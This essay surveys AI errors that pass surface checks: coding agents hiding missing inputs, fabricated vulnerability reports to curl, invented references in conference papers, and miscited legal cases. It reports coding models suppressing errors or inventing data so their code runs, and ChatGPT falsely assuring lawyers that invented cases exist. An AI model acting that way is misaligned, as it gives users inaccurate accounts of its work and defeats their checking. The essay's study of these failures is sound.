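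Twiss suspects the cause is training models on whether users accept their code. Inexperienced users tend to accept code that runs, so a model trained on their choices would learn to avoid crashes, if necessary by removing safety checks or making up data. Twiss offers this as an educated guess, without inside knowledge of how the companies train their models. The test can't show that this explanation is better than the alternatives, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides any use of acceptance data. Rewards for passing automated tests could also teach a model to avoid crashes, and newer models may follow the code-only instruction more strictly.

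The easiest way to get better evidence is to repeat the test with many column names and with commentary allowed. If the substitutions disappear, the prompt mostly caused them. A company that runs a coding assistant could also check whether users accept code that hides a missing input more often than code that reports it. If they don't, training on acceptance data wouldn't reward hiding missing inputs. The most direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for user acceptance and the other for correctness as judged by experts, and then compare how often each invents a substitute for missing data.

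Others have seen the same behavior in larger programs. Researchers at Columbia DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, tested in November 2025, and found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of reporting them. In a journal application, an agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for an AI service. The request for a summary failed, and the user saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" where the summary should have been. The researchers chose the features and classified the failures themselves, so this is good evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how often it does.

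Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a similar repair to Vendetect, the security company's tool for finding copied code. Vendetect crashed on a user's files, and Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself), an explanation that seemed plausible even to the engineer who had written the function. Claude's rewrite of the function stopped the crash but also eliminated all of Vendetect's output. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's Mac treated as the same file. Unlike the project in Twiss's example, Vendetect had unit tests, and the rewritten code failed them.

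### A translation that changes the arithmetic

Code can also change its meaning when nothing is missing. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two versions look almost identical and give the same results for ordinary numbers. But a C `int` has a fixed size, usually 32 bits with a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that maximum is *undefined behavior*, so the C standard places no requirement on what happens next. The result may wrap around to a large negative number, or the program may crash. Python integers grow as needed, so the Python version returns 2,147,483,648.

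Trail of Bits presents this as a change of meaning that all three models missed. That seems a little harsh, because the Python version gives the right answer wherever C defines one. It matters if the original program relied on its particular compiler's behavior, which, as Trail of Bits points out, nobody can tell from the function alone. The problem is clearer with unsigned integers, which can't be negative, because C requires them to wrap around. Adding 1 to the largest 32-bit unsigned integer, 4,294,967,295, gives 0 in C and 4,294,967,296 in Python, so a literal translation of a checksum that depends on wrapping would be wrong. Both versions run without errors, and a test that uses only small numbers passes.

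### Vulnerability reports that nobody ran

A compiler can't catch an invented function that appears only in a written report. Curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019, the project began offering a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has documented what happened when people began using AI to write the reports.

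In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, from January 2024, Stenberg describes a neatly written report of a memory error, with a proposed fix. He read the code three times in 19 minutes, couldn't find the error, and asked the reporter where it was. After several more exchanges full of invented details, he closed the report the same day. Stenberg argues that bad reports are worse when they look better, because they take longer to dismiss.

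A May 2025 report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), looked more like real work because it contained attack code, setup instructions and output from GDB, a tool for examining a running program. The output showed curl crashing in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, with memory overwritten by a repeated letter A, a common sign of this kind of attack. The prefix `ngtcp2` belongs to a real library that curl can use. In the slides for a talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the function doesn't exist, the GDB session is made up, and the crash doesn't happen. Searching the source code or running the report's own GDB command would have exposed the invented name in seconds.

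*Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that by July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours in total. The 20% figure is a maintainer's judgment, based partly on writing style, and Stenberg's later estimate of 30–70% shows how uncertain it is.

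*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts from the talk several remedies the project tried. The project used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, then moved them back on March 1, still without rewards.

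The reports then improved sharply. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg writes that slop is no longer a problem, even though almost every report now uses AI. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, at about twice the volume of 2025. Asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg replied as bagder that only the tools had changed. But the project had also ended its rewards, which probably discouraged some careless reporters. Still, maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better tools are probably a large part of the explanation.

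Good reports also take time to check. *The pressure*, a post from May 2026, describes more than one detailed report arriving a day and Stenberg spending almost all day working through them. The maintainers refused new vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. In the autumn, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, one of them rated high severity.

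Wrong findings are now rarer, but they can be harder to recognize than an invented function. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg goes through 45 AI findings about curl. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. In the remaining case, curl's code was already safe, and the suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

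## Fabricated references in conference papers

Invented references regularly get past experts, even though a reference should be easier to check than a bug report because it names one work that a reader can look up. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where several specialists review each paper before the organizers accept it. One of the most prestigious is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepted about a quarter of the 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025.

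In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found hundreds of invented citations. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 that the company's staff confirmed by hand. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

GPTZero sells the citation checker it used and advertises it in the report, so the company gains if the problem looks serious. But it published all 100 references with notes on what is wrong with each, so anyone can check them. The report gives the number of affected papers as both 53 and 51. Its table lists 51 different titles, so 51 seems to be right. Either figure is about 1% of the papers scanned.

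At least one of the 100 references, in the paper AutoSciDACT, stood for a real source. The researchers told GPTZero that they had made a mistake in generating the entry, and they supplied the correct one. The correct entry has the same first author, but its title, co-authors and identifier are different.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault. Some examples involve arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review.

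| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: nothing matches a real work | 66 | A journal article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial corruption: real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper, MuSR, with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference |
| Identifier hijacking: a real identifier that belongs to another work | 4 | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with the arXiv number of an unrelated paper |
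| Placeholder: an unfinished entry | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic hallucination: an invented title that suits the field | 1 | An article on GPT-2 by "Nanda, N.", perhaps meaning a researcher who wrote similar ones |

These percentages are rough. Ansari did all the labeling alone, and 13 of the references come from a single paper. The categories also overlap, since most of the 66 total fabrications also have titles that suit the field. Ansari gave every reference a main label and a secondary label, which guaranteed what the paper calls a critical finding, that every reference combines at least two faults.

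Hijacked identifiers are more common than the table suggests. Ansari recorded them as a secondary fault in another 29 references. A reader who clicks on a hijacked identifier finds a real paper and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

Ansari also traced one invented reference to an early version of an arXiv paper, and suggests that a language model learned it there and repeated it. But that paper and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so they may well be versions of the same work. If so, the researchers could have kept the reference from their own draft.

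### How a checker looks up a reference

Many publications have a digital object identifier (DOI), such as `10.1109/CVPR.2016.90`. A *resolver* is a service that takes an identifier or a bibliographic record and returns the matching work, or reports that there is none. Automated checkers combine several resolvers.

A checker first has to find the references in a paper and split each one into authors, title, venue, year, and identifiers. This is hard with a PDF, because references come in many styles and can run across columns or pages. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer, which has a language model compare the extracted text with an image of the page.

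The checker then searches for the work. Russinovich's *RefChecker* describes an open-source tool that queries three large databases: Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, and Crossref. Using several helps because no single database covers everything.

Next, the checker compares what it found with the reference. A common measure for titles is

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

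If the title "Deep learning" is misspelled as "Deep leaning" in a reference, one edit corrects it. The longer title has 13 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. Several audits use a threshold of 0.9, which would accept this typo. RefChecker also compares authors, and it flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60% of them match. It doesn't flag a reference just because the year is off by one.

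A language model searches the web for each flagged reference's exact title, authors, and venue, then rates fabrication as likely, uncertain, or unlikely. CiteTracer also searches the web last. It first compares the reference with those it has already verified, then follows any links, then queries eight scholarly databases, and stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real.

RefChecker's documentation has an example of a DOI that resolves to the wrong paper. The reference cites "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" by Kaiming He and colleagues, with the DOI `10.1109/CVPR.2016.91`. A program that only tests whether the link works would accept it, but that DOI belongs to "You Only Look Once", a paper on object detection from the same conference. The checker records the mismatch, searches for the cited title, and finds it under the DOI ending in `.90`. The reference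 has one wrong digit, and the checker can suggest a correction.

An arXiv number that leads to a different paper suggests fabrication if a search for the cited title also finds nothing. "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" is one example. Its arXiv number leads to an unrelated paper, and GPTZero found no paper with that title and those authors.

### False alarms and misses

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that an audit can greatly overestimate how many citations are fabricated. In January, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November, he replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check.

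Most of the difference between the two audits came from errors in extracting text from PDFs. Extraction often lost the space after a DOI, so the program looked up the DOI together with the text that followed it and counted the failed lookup as an invented identifier. The first audit labeled 939 citations "phantoms". Of these, 652 belonged to real works that the second audit verified automatically. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None was a fabrication. The first audit also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

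Reading the source files removes most of these errors, but other false alarms remain. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand, and 19 were real works missing from the databases. Another 79 were items such as blog posts, theses, and technical reports. Preprints sometimes change their titles, so the new program compares a reference with both the first and latest versions' titles. RefChecker's sample output also reports an error because a reference gives an author as Minh-Thang Luong and the database lists the same person as Thang Luong.

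When fabrication is rare, even a checker with a small false-alarm rate can flag more real references than fabricated ones. Suppose 1 reference in 500 is fabricated, and a checker catches 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. Out of 100,000 references, it flags 198 fabricated ones and 998 real ones, so only about one flag in six is right. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) reports a somewhat better result from an audit where a program flagged 2,530 references and 739 (29%) turned out to be invalid. Sorting the flagged references took 16 research assistants about a month.

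The number of flags helps show which papers to check first. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) confirmed a fabricated reference in 5% of the papers with one flag and 77% of those with four or more. Parsing errors can also cause flags, but they seldom produce several in one paper. However, about two-thirds of the papers with confirmed fabrications had only one or two flags, so checking only papers with many flags would miss most of them.

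Some fabrications are close enough to real works to be mistaken for them. One reference in İlter's sample has the correct arXiv number for a real paper, Self-Refine, but an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter's first automated pass flagged only five of the 13 fabrications, because the other eight partly matched real works. Comparing authors flagged only two of nine fabrications that mixed real and invented details, partly because an altered title often keeps the search from finding the real work.

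A database can also contain the false entry. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" listed in Google Scholar, an academic search engine, and other papers cite it. As with package registries, a lookup then returns a match for the invented entry, although here nobody needs to have intended harm. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. So a false reference doesn't prove that someone used AI. And even a perfect lookup doesn't show whether a real work supports the claim it is cited for.

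Asking a chatbot to judge references works poorly. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references each, half of them invalid, and the models were right only 38% of the time on average. They accepted more than half of the invalid references. ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, by rejecting nearly everything. The researchers turned on web search through a third-party service, which may not have given the models their full search tools.

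Developers of purpose-built checkers report much better results. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions. But the conferences had already caught all of these, so the test leaves out any that were too subtle for them to catch. It also includes no genuine references, so it can't measure false alarms. To measure those, Li and colleagues rely on artificially altered citations. *CiteAudit* (2026) combines fake references found in real papers with generated ones, and comes with a free online checker. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), another benchmark, the developers of existing tools use different measures and test data, so the tools' scores can't be compared directly.

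### How common fabricated references are

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) ran RefChecker on accepted papers from three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and a security conference, USENIX Security. This audit counts different things from GPTZero's, so its results, which look much worse, aren't directly comparable.

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Affected papers |
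|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Invented or recombined details typical of AI | About 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | Untraceable works, or real ones with a badly wrong title | 1.07% overall, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Nonexistent works, or substantially wrong author lists | About 5% with at least two, at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 |
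| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | Untraceable works, or at least two key details wrong | 1.65% overall, 2.59% in 2025 |

The results for USENIX Security are especially hard to reconcile. If one in 20 of its 2025 papers had at least two fabricated references, that would be about 22 papers in a single year. Xu and colleagues found 12 invalid references in 11 papers across six years of the conference.

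This is partly because Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. They also checked 400 references that their program had accepted and found no invalid ones, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 of the 2.2 million references they examined. They could therefore have missed far more than the 739 they found. RefChecker, by contrast, may count some obscure real works as fabricated because it relies on a language model's web search for its final verdict. Depending on the definition and the checker, the share of NeurIPS 2025 papers with a fabricated reference could be from about 1% to more than 5%.

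The rise in affected papers is clearer than their exact share. Sakai and colleagues found that the share at the main computational linguistics conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and was 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of that year. They used the same method throughout, so changes in the method can't explain the rise. These figures are probably undercounts, because their program mainly checked references that mention arXiv or one of the linguistics conferences.

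Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate the overall rate of fabrication without judging individual references. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to database records, and took the share that failed before ChatGPT's release as the normal error rate. They use the excess over that rate as their estimate of fabrication, which had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv by August 2025. For all of 2025, they project 146,932 fabricated references across four large collections. Subtracting the earlier rate removes false alarms that occur at a steady rate, but if researchers now cite more works that the databases lack, the estimate would wrongly count that increase as fabrication.

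Journals don't seem to catch many of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the estimated fabrications were still there.

Other fields have the problem too. On SSRN, a website for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, Zhao and colleagues put the excess at 1.91% of references, about five times the figure for arXiv. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education from 2025 and 2026. Most were in the proceedings of one 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers had at least one. Most of the references that looked suspicious turned out to be ordinary errors or valid variants.

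### Correct the reference or reject the paper

In a statement to Fortune about GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that the content of the affected papers is "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board suggested that some researchers may have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. The AutoSciDACT correction fits that explanation. But Shmatko and colleagues point out that, under the conference's policy on language models, invented citations are grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper.

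The statement drew criticism. In a sarcastically titled blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let researchers correct them, and what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Ansari rejects the idea that these errors are harmless. A reader can still identify a source when a name is misspelled, but an invented source provides no evidence for the claim and gives other researchers nothing to check.

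Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They argue that researchers can pick up a false entry from a database in good faith, and that one or two such entries usually call for a correction. They would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission.

The board is right that the main result may survive, because an invented reference doesn't make a theorem false or an experiment fail. But an invented reference does show that nobody opened the cited work, and the paper with 13 of them gives good reason to doubt the care taken with the rest of the work. A single wrong DOI for a real paper gives almost no reason for such doubt, so a rule that treats the two alike would be hard to defend.

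ICLR rejected papers with fabricated references during its 2026 review. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026). Li and colleagues count 807 fabricated references across 647 rejected submissions.

ACL, the leading computational linguistics conference, went further in 2026 and rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted. According to ACL, an automated system flagged references during the final checks before publication, and senior organizers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The rule applied whether a person or a model had written the reference. The organizers later said the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. The four chairs who signed the rejection statement also edited the conference proceedings, which include the study by Sakai and colleagues that argues against such penalties.

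Penalties are likely to fall mostly on less experienced researchers. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers. The fabricated references could reflect less knowledge of the literature as much as less care.

The policies now in force make authors responsible for their references, but the stated consequences differ:

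- ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model and can reject a paper without review for breaking its rules. Li and colleagues report that ICML and the security conference ACM CCS announced similar policies for 2026.
- ACL rejects papers that cite nonexistent works, even after acceptance.
- NeurIPS, in its 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, requires authors to verify citations and makes them responsible for any errors that AI introduces.
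- arXiv can ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, as Tay explains. Invented references are one example. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them.

Many researchers don't do the checking these rules assume. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Software screening cost about four cents a paper in one of the scans by Russinovich and colleagues. The greater burden is the time people spend checking the references that the software flags. A conference that skipped this step would reject many papers whose flagged references are real.

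## Legal citations that are real but do not support the claim

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322, for the quotation "The duty to supervise is nondelegable". The citation passes a lookup because the case is real. It is a 2003 decision by a federal court in New York, and the opinion starts on page 309 of volume 217 of Federal Rules Decisions. But the quotation, which should be on page 322, does not appear in the opinion.

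As with academic references, someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the claim.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known court case about AI errors, *Mata v. Avianca*, mainly involved citations to cases that did not exist. In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court couldn't find them and asked for copies. The lawyers asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases and got the reply that they "indeed exist" and were in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The copies they gave the court also came from ChatGPT. Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty.

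One of the fake opinions in this case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, itself cites several real cases that don't support its points, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel attached the opinion to the order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis then both briefly carried the opinion's full text, with working links to its citations.

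Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by November 2026, with about 60% of the cases from that year.

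Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database on October 12, when it had 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, and its court records are easier to search than those of most countries. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' 587 entries recorded a professional sanction. The AI tool is unknown in most of the lawyers' entries, so the database is a poor guide to which tools are safest.

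The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of the fall may reflect delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and Robert's article, but only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were probably older decisions.

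Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases "all things considered". The evidence on models is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The share with a nonexistent case or the wrong case name fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

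The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors go unnoticed. It probably misses more misused real cases than invented ones, since an opponent who can't find a case will notice the problem immediately.

### Tools that retrieve real documents

One remedy for invented cases is to give the model real ones. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a database for documents related to the question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations on this basis. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims on three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers.

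The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 were about law specific to a place or time, such as a rule that a later court had overturned. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

Graders with legal expertise read every answer and marked it incorrect if it contained any false information. A correct answer was *grounded* if its sources supported its main claims, *ungrounded* if it cited no sources for them, and *misgrounded* if it cited sources that didn't support them or didn't apply. For example, an answer that correctly said the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would be misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues counted incorrect and misgrounded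 answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one question in six, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about a fifth for Lexis+ AI and nearly half for each of the other two. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

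All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, so retrieval helped. But the figures don't measure how often a real citation fails to support its claim, because they count whole answers and combine misgrounded answers with incorrect ones.

Retrieval can return a document that has similar wording but comes from the wrong state or an earlier period. The model can also misread the right document. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

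The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have since changed. Independent tests of current versions are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research on legal AI, found that studies appear slowly, cover few products and measure different tasks.

Recent evidence suggests that the problem continues but doesn't show how common it is. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the nonprofit Free Law Project describes a test of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted filing claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

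### A real case with the opposite holding

A court's *holding* is the legal rule or outcome it decides. In one of the answers Magesh and colleagues collected, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the holding in *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. A lookup would have confirmed the case's name, court, year and link.

Robers had obtained mortgages by fraud and had to repay the banks' losses, minus the value of any property returned. The banks had taken the houses and later sold them. Westlaw's tool answered that taking the houses counts as a return of part of the loan. The Court held that taking the houses returned none of the lost property, because the property the banks had lost was money.

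Suppose a bank loses $200,000, takes a house worth $150,000, and later sells it for $120,000. The borrower owes $50,000 under the tool's version of the holding, but $80,000 under the actual one.

A citation can also name the right case but point to the wrong part of it. When a judge disagrees with the majority, publishers print the dissent with the rest of the decision, under the same name, year and link, but the dissent is not the law. Verma took a correct citation to *United States v. Seckinger* for the rule that courts read unclear contracts against whoever drafted them, and changed only the page number, to a page in the dissent that did not state the rule. GPT-5 still accepted the citation, explaining that the passage reflected the rule.

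### What a support check requires

To check whether a case supports a claim, a reader has to find the relevant passage, compare it with the claim, and make sure the decision still stands.

A cited passage can be hard to find in free databases, which often lack page numbers because the numbering comes from commercial publishers' editions. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents that search legal databases and the web, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

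Finding a claim's words in an opinion doesn't show that the court agreed with the claim, because an opinion also sets out the facts and both sides' arguments, including ones the court rejects. Westlaw's tool once cited a case as recognizing that a federal law was unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

Lawyers check whether a decision still stands with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. The main citators require a paid subscription, though Hicks writes that Free Law Project is building a free one. A reader who looks up only the cited case in a citator can still miss the problem. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a California rule that let police search a car for a driver's identification without a warrant. The rule came from an earlier case, *Arturo D.*, which *Lopez* overturned, so a citator could correctly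 list *Lopez* as good law even though the rule was no longer valid.

### How reliable the checks are

Experts don't always agree on whether a case supports a claim. Verma asked three legal analysts to judge citations, some of which he had deliberately made wrong. All three agreed on nine in ten citations from court opinions and eight in ten from briefs. Their answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Each analyst judged only 23 citations of each kind, so these figures are rough. Magesh and colleagues got a similar result when a fourth person graded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and matched them on 85.4%.

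Three studies from 2026 measured how well models find different errors. Demir and Canbaz (*When Citations Mislead?*) gave seven models the full text of New York decisions and asked whether each of 3,396 claims was supported, contradicted, or not found. Verma gave 14 model configurations the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation had no page number. Liu and colleagues' agents had to find the decisions themselves.

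| Error | Correctly identified | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reversed | 96% on average | Demir and Canbaz |
| Majority's holding credited to the dissent, or the reverse | 86% on average | Demir and Canbaz |
| Claim not found in the decision | 79% on average | Demir and Canbaz |
| Unrelated case cited | 93–100% | Verma |
| Wrong page of the right case, in opinions | 37–61% | Verma |
| Wrong page of the right case, in briefs | 52–83% | Verma |
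| Altered quotation | 95% with GPT-5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Misrepresented content | 83% with GPT-5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Wrong page of the right case | 53% with GPT-5 | Liu and colleagues |

Models seem good at detecting when a case is about something else or directly contradicts the claim. They do much worse when the passage is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation falsely stated that the page contained supporting text. A lawyer who read only that explanation would have no reason to doubt the citation.

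A simple text search would catch most cases in which GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a direct quotation, because the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of them. The search would need to allow for the brackets lawyers use to mark small changes, as in "[T]he parties".

All three tests use mostly artificial errors, and a wrong page number is often a harmless slip. Demir and Canbaz's results also depend on a strict standard. On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't contain. One such claim described an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the section number of the law, so the right answer was "not found", even though the description was legally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash performed best, accepting only 3.7% of the claims the decision didn't contain, but Demir and Canbaz had also used it to help build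 the test.

False alarms also matter. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of Verma's valid citations, but it missed 63.5% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o missed 39.4% of the wrong pages but flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. Telling the models to check the exact page made them find more errors but also raise more false alarms.

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would find about four of the five errors and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 95 citations. A lawyer would have to read about 18 cited passages to find the four errors, and one error would remain.

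### What checking costs

Checking citations with agents takes many steps. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and each excerpt had about 3.5 citations on average. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would need more than 400 steps. A complete check would take longer, because GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts. It found 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right. Half of the brief excerpts contained deliberate errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false in a brief with fewer errors.

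None of these studies measured how long a lawyer would need for the same work. Access to the decisions can also be expensive. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases may charge up to $100 per query and that the US federal courts' system charges by the page.

Free legal databases have gaps too. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, Free Law Project's database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. These gaps are hardest on people representing themselves, who make up most of the US entries in Charlotin's database and usually have no subscription to a commercial legal database.

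## Flawed proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose

A new proof can't be checked against a database the way a lawyer can look up a cited case and read what the court held. Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary prose with formulas, and leave out steps that an expert can supply. An expert usually checks the proof by reading it, filling in the missing steps, and making sure that each cited theorem applies. A proof checker such as Lean can help only after someone has translated the proof into a formal language.

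### The First Proof challenge

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten research problems whose solutions they had not released. Their project, First Proof, gave anyone with an AI system about a week to solve them. The problems were lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones. In *First Proof* (2026), the team warned that the list was not yet a benchmark.

The team had already tried the problems on the best public models. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models wrote a confident proof of every problem, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch of a proof of the first was also online, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps.

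OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at at least five. OpenAI at first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct. It changed its mind after reading the First Proof team's commentary and other people's analysis, but didn't say what the flaw was.

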